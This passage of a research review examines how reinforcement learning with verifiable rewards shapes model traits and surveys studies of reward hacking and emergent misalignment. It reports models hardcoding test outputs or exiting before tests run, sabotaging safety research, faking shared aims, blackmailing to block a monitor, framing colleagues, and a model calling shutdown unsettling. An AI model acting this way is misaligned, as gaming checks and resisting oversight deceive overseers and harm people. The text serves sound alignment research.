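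This evidence may make the theory look better supported than it is. Marks and colleagues point out that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later, so researchers may mostly find the inherited ones. Researchers have found features specific to post-trained models, though these made up under 1% of the features in one study. Many of these post-training features relate to refusals, to questions about the model's emotions, or to the markers that separate the user's text from the model's.

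### What a reward for correctness should do to a character

The persona selection model implies that training that rewards only correct answers should strengthen traits that help solve problems, such as care and persistence, although it makes no specific prediction about this kind of training. The reward does not directly constrain other traits, which could stay the same, drift, or change along with the useful ones because the same characters tend to have both. For example, if the careful solutions in the pretraining text come mostly from textbook authors, who seldom joke, rewarding care could make a model less funny.

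Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, derive a formal version of this for an ideal end point under a KL penalty. They treat an answer as a style of writing plus a line of reasoning, and find that

new probability of a style ∝ old probability × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × μ]

where μ is the chance that the reference model solves the problem when it writes in that style, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model writes carefully 30% of the time and succeeds in 80% of those attempts, writes breezily 60% of the time and succeeds in 40%, and writes like a small child 10% of the time and succeeds in 10%. With β = 0.5, the new probabilities are about 44%, 52% and 4%. If the careful style comes in a warm and a cold version that succeed equally often, their proportions to each other don't change.

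In real training, every token in a successful rollout gets the same credit, and the more common of two equally good options is reinforced more. A harmless trait that is already common could therefore become more common even if it doesn't help the model solve problems.

In a controlled experiment, Oh and colleagues trained copies of one model on grade-school mathematics with different methods, then used the PersonaGym benchmark to test how consistently each copy stayed in a role. The score fell from 3.19 to 3.06 after RLVR, and to 2.53 after SFT on reference answers. When they repeated RLVR with a randomly chosen character in each prompt, the score rose to 3.41. Both RLVR runs used the same verifier reward, so rewarding correctness doesn't by itself make a model worse at playing roles. The range of characters in the training prompts seems to matter more.

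They also argue that RLVR makes a model's math performance depend less on the character it plays. On MATH-500, the starting model scored 46.0% with its best character and 28.6% with its worst, and the RLVR model scored 49.6% and 34.0%. Their measure of stability, the ratio of worst to best score, therefore rose from 0.62 to 0.69. But adding the average gain of 4.3 points to both of the starting model's scores would raise the ratio to 0.65, about half of the improvement. The standard deviation across characters stayed at 3.8 points. Training with varied characters had a much clearer effect, raising the worst score to 41.0%.

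The other comparison uses released models. A language model judge rated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer as more like a kindergartener's than that of the RLVR-trained Qwen3-32B in 50.2% of pairs, and rated Qwen3-32B's as more like a kindergartener's in 33.0%. The models differ in size, maker and nearly every stage of training, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of RLVR.

### Measuring a trait inside and outside the model

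To compute a persona vector, researchers run a model on the same questions under two kinds of instruction, one that brings out a trait and one that suppresses it. They then take the difference between the mean activations, as they do for reasoning habits. The projection of a new activation h onto the vector v then gives a single number for the trait:

projection = (h · v) / length of v

Suppose the trait's direction is v = (3, 4), which has length 5. An activation of (2, 1) then has a projection onto v of (6 + 4)/5 = 2. If training changes the activation on the same text to (3, 2), the projection rises to 3.4. An investigator can repeat this measurement at every saved checkpoint and plot the trait during training.

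As with features, the projection can rise just because the text has changed, so the investigator should run both the base and the RL model on both sets of answers. If the two models give the same projection on the same text, training has changed what the model writes but not how it represents the trait when processing that text. Training may also have rotated the trait's direction, as it did the backtracking direction, so the investigator should compute a second vector from the RL model and check that steering with either vector still produces the trait.

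An investigator can measure a trait from a model's outputs, by counting behaviours such as admissions of ignorance or having another model rate the answers, or from its activations, by projecting them onto a vector for the trait. The two can disagree because ratings depend on wording, while a projection depends on whatever the vector has picked up. A model could drop the phrases that a judge model associates with flattery and still give in to the user. An internal state can also affect behaviour without showing in the text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along a direction for desperation, and it cheated more on coding tasks with no clearly visible sign of desperation in its writing.

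A projection can mislead too. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested whether finding emotion directions from stories requires a language model. Averaging fixed vectors for the words in a story, without processing context, was enough to identify the emotion, even on new topics and when the story never named it. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife contains many words that often occur near "desperate". An investigator who finds that a "desperation" projection has grown should therefore check whether the model is just writing about more desperate situations. Steering tests whether the direction affects behaviour, and averaged word vectors can't explain an effect found that way.

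### Confidence

RLVR's effect on stated confidence is easier to isolate than its effect on most traits, because researchers can compare the confidence with the share of correct answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so some questions were more uncertain than others. After training, they asked the model to state its confidence along with each answer.

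The study used two measures, expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC. ECE groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right, and ten at 50% and gets five right, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that stated confidence is no better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

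| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other test sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RL with a calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After RLVR, calibration error fell on HotpotQA and rose on the other datasets. RLVR probably raised stated confidence on all of them, and the error fell on HotpotQA only because the answers got better. A model that always claims 100% confidence has an AUROC of 0.50 and an expected calibration error (ECE) equal to its error rate, which for the RLVR model would be 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other datasets. The RLVR model's figures match all of these. The base model's average confidence can't have been higher than about 93% in either case, because the gap between average confidence and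 accuracy can't exceed the ECE.

The base model's confidence was hardly informative even before training, and the RLVR model still contained some information about its likely mistakes. On HotpotQA, the probability it gave to the tokens of its own answer had an AUROC of 0.72, although its stated confidence was no better than chance. In a second run on 15,000 mathematics problems, the answer probability was nearly useless (0.52), but a linear classifier reading the last layer's activations reached 0.65.

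An ordinary right-or-wrong reward gives the model no reason to state its doubts, because it scores only the answer. Damani and colleagues therefore added a penalty for misplaced confidence, known as the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3² − 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.49, while stating 100% gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. In general, stating the true probability p gives an average reward of p². The model therefore gains most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability. With the Brier penalty alone, it could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

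As the table's last row shows, the added penalty barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and made stated confidence informative on tasks outside the training set. Prompting alone did much less. Telling the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other sets. An ECE of 0.39 is about the base model's level, which suggests that part of the damage to calibration was reversible. *RL-ARC* (2026) proposes a similar reward that also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

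These experiments isolate RLVR well because both runs began from the same pretrained model. But they cover only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and the model was never asked for a confidence estimate during the ordinary RLVR run. A model already trained to state its confidence when RLVR begins might keep doing so for longer.

### Willingness to say "I don't know"

When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, saying "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, while a guess sometimes earns the full reward. If every training problem has an answer, training should therefore make the model say "I don't know" less often.

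Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used PPO to train four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They instructed the models in every prompt to answer "I don't know" if they didn't know. After training, all four models gave that answer to unanswerable questions less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 30% to 8% on the unanswerable problems in UMWP, a human-labelled set. Even before training, the models' average rates across the unanswerable sets were only between 0 and 20%.

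A model can invent a fact to reach an answer. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one. The rest average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The original problem says that the numbers start at 1, which makes the answer 7, but the researchers deleted that condition. The trained model assumed without basis that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, which is only one of many consistent solutions.

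The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those.

| Model | UMWP: ordinary RL | UMWP: 10% unanswerable | SelfAware: ordinary RL | SelfAware: 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

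The figures show how often each model answered "I don't know" to questions without answers. The models learned to do this in mathematics and then also did it on SelfAware, a set of factual questions such as where all the aliens are. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But the test used only unanswerable factual questions, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. The evidence is better in mathematics, where the models still solved most of the answerable problems. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and stayed at 72% on MATH-500.

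The rewards help explain why the smallest model barely responded. Suppose a model can't tell whether a problem has an answer, a share u of the problems have none, and it solves a share p of the rest. Saying "I don't know" earns u on average, and trying earns (1 − u)p. At u = 0.1, the model earns more by trying if it solves more than 11% of the answerable problems. At u = 0.3, it has to solve more than 43%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to say "I don't know" reliably only when 30% of the problems were unanswerable. The other models learned to do so at 10%, so they were probably detecting signs in the text that a problem was faulty. Too many unanswerable problems can also lower accuracy on the answerable ones. At u = 0.5, a model that can't tell the difference should never try, and the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answerable problems fell from about 36% to 25% with that mixture.

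The two instruction-tuned models often learned to say "I don't know" within 50 steps, while the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning can quickly strengthen a habit from earlier training, though the experiment did not test the internal mechanism. About 13% of the supposedly unanswerable problems failed a hand check of 300 samples, so some of the rewards probably trained the models to give up on problems they could have solved.

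Rewarding abstention doesn't always work. *Omni-Persona* (2026) trained models to answer questions about particular people from text, images and sound. The models still leaned towards answering, even though the reward explicitly favoured abstaining when the person was absent.

These findings don't show that RLVR gives a model many false beliefs. In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, training on HotpotQA left accuracy on other tasks almost unchanged, but the model gave its wrong answers there with more confidence. Because abstentions and wrong answers both count as failures, accuracy can't show whether wrong answers have replaced admissions of ignorance. An evaluation needs to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

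### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to put agreeing with users or pleasing them ahead of accuracy. The effect of a correctness reward should depend on the training prompts. If a prompt contains the user's mistaken guess, agreeing with it earns no reward, so training should suppress the habit. Ordinary mathematics problems contain no opinions to agree with, so training on them should leave the trait unchanged. A fair test would give the base and RL models the same problems with and without a wrong suggestion from the user, and count how often the suggestion changes a right answer to a wrong one.

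Sofroniew and colleagues found a direction for "loving" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was especially active in the overly supportive parts of its answers. Steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. For example, when a user claimed to paint events before they happened, the unsteered model politely explained coincidence and memory errors, while the model steered towards "loving" encouraged the belief and called it a gift. A model could therefore become harsher as training makes it less sycophantic, so an investigator should measure both traits.

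These results show how sycophancy works in one model after Anthropic's full post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of RLVR. The experiments on confidence and abstention do, but they didn't measure sycophancy.

### Emotional expression

To find the emotion directions, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. These directions affect behaviour. When the model chose between activities, steering it towards "blissful" while it read an activity's description made it like that activity more, and steering it towards "hostile" made it like the activity less. The researchers say these results don't imply that the model has any subjective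 experience.

They then applied the same directions to the pretrained and post-trained versions of the model, reading the activations just before the Assistant's answer, when both versions had processed the same text. After post-training, the directions for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy" were more active, and those for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" were less active. The shift was similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts, with a correlation of 0.90, so it looks like a general change of tone. When asked about being withdrawn from service, the pretrained version wrote that it would accept the decision, while the post-trained version called the prospect unsettling.

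The overall pattern of emotions was similar before and after post-training, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. This supports the idea that post-training mostly adjusts existing representations. But the researchers assumed that the emotion directions kept their meaning and didn't measure whether they had rotated. More importantly, the comparison covers everything Anthropic did after pretraining, including training on the Assistant's character, so the gloomier tone can't be attributed to verifiable rewards.

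In transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning tasks, directions for "unsettled", "paranoid" and "hysterical" were active when the model checked and rechecked its answer in a long chain of reasoning, and the direction for "panicked" was active when a computer interface got stuck. If RLVR makes a model check its answers more, the first three directions will be active more often in the text it writes, even if training hasn't changed its emotional representations.

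### Rewarding good traits directly

RLVR affects most traits only as a side effect, but Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried rewarding traits on purpose in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote test conversations for 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness about uncertainty and willingness to accept correction, in 12 fields such as health, law and business. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. They trained one model on a mix of 5% these conversations and 95% usual reinforcement learning data, and another on the usual data alone with the same amount of computation.

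The first model scored better on 44 of 53 evaluations from outside the training data, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant on 30 of them, and the model was significantly worse on 3. In a stricter test, the added conversations were all about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations in other areas. For example, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The persona selection model would predict this spread from one field to many if training changes the character rather than a set of separate habits.

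Rewarding the traits caused the improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues found significant improvement on seven of ten representative evaluations when they rewarded the traits, but on none when they used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness. Trait training also raised refusals, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the evaluations of good behaviour and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversation. Some of the gain could come from these extra refusals, but when neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

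The trait-trained model's good behaviour was also harder to override with instructions. An instruction to act as a careless medical adviser lowered its average score from 0.455 to about 0.336, and the ordinary model's from 0.395 to 0.144. In another test, the trait-trained model was more resistant to fine-tuning on bad medical advice than a model that had been through no reinforcement learning. That resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the trait training.

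This study shows that a small share of trait-rewarding data can change results on dozens of evaluations. Someone comparing a released model with its base after a mixed training run therefore can't attribute a change in honesty or caution to the verifier without a run that leaves that data out.

### One character or several

All these measurements assume that a trait has a roughly stable level in the trained model. *RL creates split personas* argues that reinforcement learning may instead teach a model to take on whichever character earns the most reward in each situation. Besides habits, that character would include beliefs, such as the belief that nothing in a test environment is real. The essay credits Johannes Treutlein with suggesting that a model might behave differently depending on whether it expects a program or another model to grade its work.

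Under the proposed mechanism, each reward changes both a general tendency and one specific to the situation. Suppose ten programming tasks reward ruthlessness and ten conversations penalise it. Each programming task adds one unit to general ruthlessness and one to ruthlessness when programming. Each conversation subtracts one unit from general ruthlessness and one from ruthlessness when chatting. The general tendency ends at zero, the programming tendency at +10 and the chat tendency at −10, so a test that averaged over both settings would show no change.

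In the formula from Oh and colleagues, a style's chance of success depends on the problem, so training can favour different styles for different problems. Marks and colleagues describe a similar possibility. A model that has to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could learn to play someone who lies about it, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, no character is lying, so a search for a dishonesty trait might find nothing.

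*RL creates split personas* supports its idea with examples of usually well-behaved models that cheated flagrantly in some settings, and with research in which models misbehaved only under certain conditions. It reports no new experiments and calls the idea "far from being proven". A rival explanation is that the model has one character, which tries to work out what each grader rewards. The essay objects that a model can learn to give one-word answers whenever a prompt contains "banana", without any belief about a grader that rewards them. It also concedes that its account doesn't directly explain why some models write more about graders as training goes on. One reply to the essay suggests that thinking about the grader earns more reward, even on tasks where the model does nothing wrong.

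The experiments on confidence and abstention give some evidence against a complete split between an "exam" character and the model's usual one, because overconfidence spread from HotpotQA to six other test sets and admitting ignorance spread from mathematics to factual questions. But the new questions also looked like exam items with an answer to grade, so a model with a separate "exam" character would behave the same way. The gains from rewarding good traits averaged 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations built from real users' conversations, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The difference could reflect a split, or the conversation-based evaluations may have had less room for improvement.

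A direct test would put the same question to the base and RL models in two forms, once with a note that a program will check the final answer and once as part of an ordinary conversation. For any trait, measured by behaviour or by projection, the investigator would compute

split = (RL model with the note − RL model in conversation) − (base model with the note − base model in conversation)

Subtracting the base model's difference matters because people write differently in exams and in conversation, and a pretrained model will have learned that from them. If the base model admits ignorance 20% of the time with the note and 30% in conversation, and the RL model does so 2% and 28% of the time, the split is −26 − (−10) = −16 points. Averaging the two settings would show a fall from 25% to 15%, which hides that training almost removed the habit with the note and barely changed it in conversation.

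## What happens when the grader rewards cheating

The experiments on confidence and abstention used verifiers that were nearly always right. A set of code tests is less reliable because it covers only a few of the inputs a program might receive, so a wrong program can pass. A model that earns the reward by exploiting the verifier instead of solving the task is reward hacking. RLVR reinforces this behavior just as it reinforces correct solutions. Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether a model that learns to cheat on tests also starts to misbehave elsewhere.

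### How a flawed test pays for a false solution

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the median of a list, and the verifier runs two tests. The list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, and the list 5, 9, 7, 1 should give 6. The program in one rollout sorts the list and finds the middle. The program in another returns 2 if the first number is 3 and returns 6 otherwise. Both programs pass, so both get a reward of 1. If a group of eight rollouts has two general solutions, two hardcoded ones and four failures, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and all four passing rollouts get an advantage of +1. The update then makes the line that checks for the number 3 more probable by the same rule as the line that sorts the list, because GRPO receives only the score from the verifier.

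Cheating has the largest advantage over honest work on problems the model finds hard. Suppose honest attempts pass 40% of the time, hardcoded ones always pass, and the model hardcodes in 2% of its rollouts. The mean reward is then 0.412. The push formula gives hardcoding 0.02 × 0.588 ≈ +0.012 and honest work 0.98 × (−0.012) ≈ −0.012. Training therefore suppresses honest work from the start, even though honest work earns 95% of the rewards. Wen and colleagues showed that rewarding answers favours correct reasoning only if it passes more often than flawed reasoning, and in this example hardcoding passes more often.

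The model has to produce a cheat before training can reward it. Researchers often speed this up by describing the loopholes in the prompt. Another method is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains the model on invented articles and blog posts about a claim until it behaves as if the claim were true. Either way, the model has read about cheating before it cheats, which can affect what it learns from cheating.

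### Cheating that spread

The best-known experiment is reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025). This account of it comes from two later papers that reproduced parts of it, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) and *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). The Anthropic researchers told a model about several exploits, through synthetic document finetuning (SDF) or in the prompt, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on the company's own coding tasks, where the exploits worked. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims, although the coding tasks didn't reward any of this. When the training prompt said that the exploits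 were acceptable, the models still cheated but mostly didn't develop the other misbehaviour.

This spread from narrow training to general bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, using SFT and no reinforcement learning. The model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

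SFT shows the model thousands of complete bad answers, whereas reinforcement learning provides only a score, so it was unclear whether a score would be enough to cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained the reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice on health, law or car maintenance, and the models became broadly misaligned. However, the graders were language models rather than verifiers, and giving wrong medical advice is closer to malice than hardcoding a test answer is. For reward hacking on real coding tasks, they report more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

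They also found that after reinforcement learning, a version of o3-mini with no safety training was substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. Safety training made no such difference in similar SFT experiments on GPT-4o. This makes sense if reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what the model already writes. A safety-trained model seldom writes anything malicious for a reward to strengthen, but SFT supplies the malicious text.

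### The toxic persona feature

One explanation for the spread, the persona selection model, is that training on a response strengthens the sort of character who would give it. In human writing, people who rig tests or give dangerous advice are often dishonest in other ways too, so rewarding one of their habits could strengthen the others.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle-layer activations, using text from its pretraining data. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers and measured how much each feature's average activation rose on 44 test prompts. They steered with each of the 1,000 most promising features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Steering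 the original GPT-4o towards it caused misalignment, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment.

This is good evidence that training strengthened an existing mechanism. The feature was more active after fine-tuning, it already had an effect in the original model, and counteracting it removed much of the new behaviour. The autoencoder learned its features from pretraining text, so it wasn't tailored to the misaligned models. For the same reason, it might miss features created by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good answers restored normal behaviour, so the original character seems to have remained available.

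But the researchers found the feature in models trained with SFT. For the o3-mini models trained with reinforcement learning, the evidence for a persona is their written reasoning, which sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". This suggests a similar mechanism but doesn't show that the same feature controls it.

### Tracing the features to text

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models, also using only SFT. They compared each model trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with a copy trained on good advice in the same field, because any training on medical text, for example, will strengthen some medical features. The harmful advice raised misalignment to between 17% and 35%. It strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to make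 an assistant break its rules, and suppressed features for refusals and for the assistant's identity.

About a fifth of the features chosen for testing caused misalignment under steering. The most powerful, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never caused misalignment. How much a feature had grown didn't predict how strongly it could cause misalignment, so ranking features by growth isn't enough to find the important ones.

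To find out what kind of text these features represent, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the features. Stories about villains, domination and harmful agents recurred among the top results. The documents came from an open collection because the developers haven't disclosed the models' training data. The results therefore show what the features respond to, but only suggest where the models learned them.

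The researchers then fine-tuned models on the documents they had found, but this didn't reliably cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. A villainous theme is therefore not enough, and either the question-and-answer form or the machine-written phrasing must contribute. The persona explanation could account for the form, because an answer in the assistant's voice shows what the assistant is like rather than describing someone else, as a story about a villain does.

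### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

The persona explanation also suggests why Anthropic's permissive prompt helped. If the developer permits an exploit, using it no longer implies a dishonest character. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt described two ways to pass: hardcoding the expected outputs or exiting the program before the tests ran. They scored misalignment from 0 to 1, averaged across ten measures. In one, the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being introduced. In another, a trading assistant could frame a colleague to get a larger role.

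Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. The cheating models had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. With an inoculation prompt, however, models that cheated scored about the same as models that had never learned to.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same permission before RL, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates, and judged its own cheating more leniently. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. A model's stated views on cheating are therefore a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will change it. When other documents linked cheating to particular ethical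 views, models that learned to cheat adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, found no clear benefit from inoculation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model six times, each with a different addition to the prompt or none. Runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misalignment on the two tests where most of it appeared. One run per prompt is too few to overturn the Llama result, and the team later suspected that the KL penalty used in these runs had reduced misalignment.

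Inoculation may work for a different reason than the persona explanation gives. The model might have tied its bad behaviour to the permissive prompt, so that tests without the prompt miss it. Repeating the misalignment tests with the prompt in place would check for this. Developers can also penalise cheating when they detect it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares such penalties with inoculation on a small Qwen model that could overwrite its own tests. The best methods performed about as well as training without the loophole.

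### Cheating that hardly spread

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) report much less spread in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution, using synthetic documents, then SFT, then GRPO with a language model as judge. The constitution's five rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six named cheeses to six others. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, which made it easy to see whether later training eroded them.

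One version of the constitution, "assigned rules", said that the rules applied because it assigned them. Another, "value-grounded rules", derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. The researchers then trained both models and the original on varied coding tasks with exploitable graders for 50 steps, with 40 tasks per step and 8 attempts per task.

The researchers measured cheating on new problems whose tests contradicted the task, so that any pass was a cheat, and told the models to stop and report such tests. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Rewarding cheating also taught the assigned-rules and value-grounded models to break the rule against it. Their rates reached 52% and 13%, but repeat runs varied so much that the researchers don't treat this as a real difference.

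The wider damage was small. After every training run, at most 0.5% of answers showed egregious emergent misalignment, such as advocating violence or AI supremacy. Each test had 200 answers, so 0.5% is a single answer, and the true rate could be nearly 3%. On a test in which the models could leak confidential files or let someone die, harmful actions became slightly more common after the training that rewarded cheating.

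Dishonesty increased more, but cheating doesn't seem to be the main cause. The researchers also trained both models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, with graders that didn't let the models edit the tests. They then measured how often each model, under pressure, said something it believed to be false.

| Model | Lying before coding RL | After ordinary coding RL | After reward-hacking RL |
|---|---|---|---|
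| Assigned rules | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| Value-grounded rules | 18.2% | 22.7% | 20.0% |

Compared with ordinary coding RL, rewarding cheating led to 4.2 points more lying in one model and 2.7 points less in the other. Both differences are uncertain because the figures for ordinary coding come from one run per model. But a reader who saw only the first and last columns might have blamed the exploits for the whole 10.8-point rise in the assigned-rules model.

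The preference for America shows the same problem. Both models almost always chose the American company before the coding training, but after ordinary coding RL they did so only 59.5% and 77.0% of the time, even though the bug-fixing reward had nothing to do with America. The cheese preference survived in most runs, but not all. After reward-hacking RL, one assigned-rules model chose the listed cheese on 359 of 360 questions (99.7%) and another on only 46.4%.

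The researchers also tried to protect the rules by mixing questions about the constitution into the reward-hacking training. This didn't reduce cheating on the coding tests, but it did on everyday writing tasks with an exploitable measure, such as a thank-you note scored by its count of words like "grateful". The two models cheated on these tasks 26% and 24% of the time, compared with 37% for both when the added material was ordinary chat. Rewarding the rules in conversation therefore reduced cheating only there, much as the idea of split personas would predict.

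In a separate experiment, a language model judge rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests and the constitution-trained models to 60%, but by 120 steps the gap had nearly closed. In the constitution-trained models, 92% of harmful answers followed an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% in the original. One such argument was that a shiv was "just a small weapon". The constitution-trained models seem to have kept the rule against harm and narrowed its scope, though written reasoning alone can't establish what happened inside them. A model trained on a constitution without that rule learned to give harmful answers about as slowly, so the rule wasn't what slowed the training.

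### Why the results differ

| Study | Model | Training | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic model | RL, with SDF or hints | Broad |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | SFT on bad advice or code | Broad |
| Wang and colleagues | o3-mini | RL with language model graders | Broad, and stronger without safety training |
| Vetter and colleagues | Four open models | SFT on harmful advice | Broad, 17–35% |
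| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | RL with hints | Clear, unless inoculated by prompt |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and gpt-oss | RL, with SDF or hints | Inconsistent |
| Khursheed and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | RL after character training | Slight |

The starting model probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI had already trained the gpt-oss models extensively before release, while the Olmo models had been through pretraining or SFT only. In the British experiments with hints, the largest gpt-oss model learned to cheat with very little increase in misalignment. That fits the o3-mini result, in which safety training limited the spread of misalignment. Some models may also be hard to misalign by any method. Even SFT on insecure code raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's misalignment score by only about 4 points.

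The environments also differed: the Llama model practised two exploits named in its prompt, while the gpt-oss model was trained on a wide range of hackable tasks. A model might learn that it is a cheater if it repeats one trick everywhere, but learn only the tricks if each task needs a different one. Nobody has tested this by varying the number of exploits and keeping everything else the same. SDF also complicates the comparison, because it raised misalignment in two of the four British models before any reinforcement learning.

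Too little training is a less likely explanation for the weak spread in gpt-oss-20b, which went through 16,000 attempts. The Llama model's misalignment appeared within 24 small updates. But the Llama models ended up cheating on nearly every training problem, while the gpt-oss model cheated on 38% of new problems that came with instructions not to cheat. These rates come from different tests, so they don't show which model had learned cheating more thoroughly.

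The choice of misalignment test may matter most. In one of the most misaligned British runs, an Olmo model framed its colleague in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. Its average over six tests was 12.8%, of which the colleague test contributed 10.8 points. Khursheed and colleagues based their 0.5% figure on open-ended questions from the same source, which could have missed a change like this one, though their test with confidential files could also have caught it. The judge's threshold matters too. When Khursheed and colleagues counted subtle misalignment, the value-grounded model scored 40.5% before any reward hacking, mostly because the judge flagged its political views.

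A comparison of a model before and after RLVR should therefore include both open-ended questions and situations in which the model could gain by doing harm. It also needs a control model trained on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. In the British experiments, even some of these control models became slightly more misaligned. If cheating does spread to other behaviour, steering the trained model away from a toxic persona feature would show whether the mechanism found after SFT also operates after RLVR.

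## Checking whether the written reasoning stays readable

Some of the evidence on reward hacking came from reading what models wrote before they answered, such as o3-mini's mentions of a "bad boy persona". This evidence is useful only if people can understand the text and the text reflects how the model reached its answer. RLVR doesn't directly reward either, because any wording that leads to a correct answer earns the same reward.

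### Why the wording stays human and why it can drift

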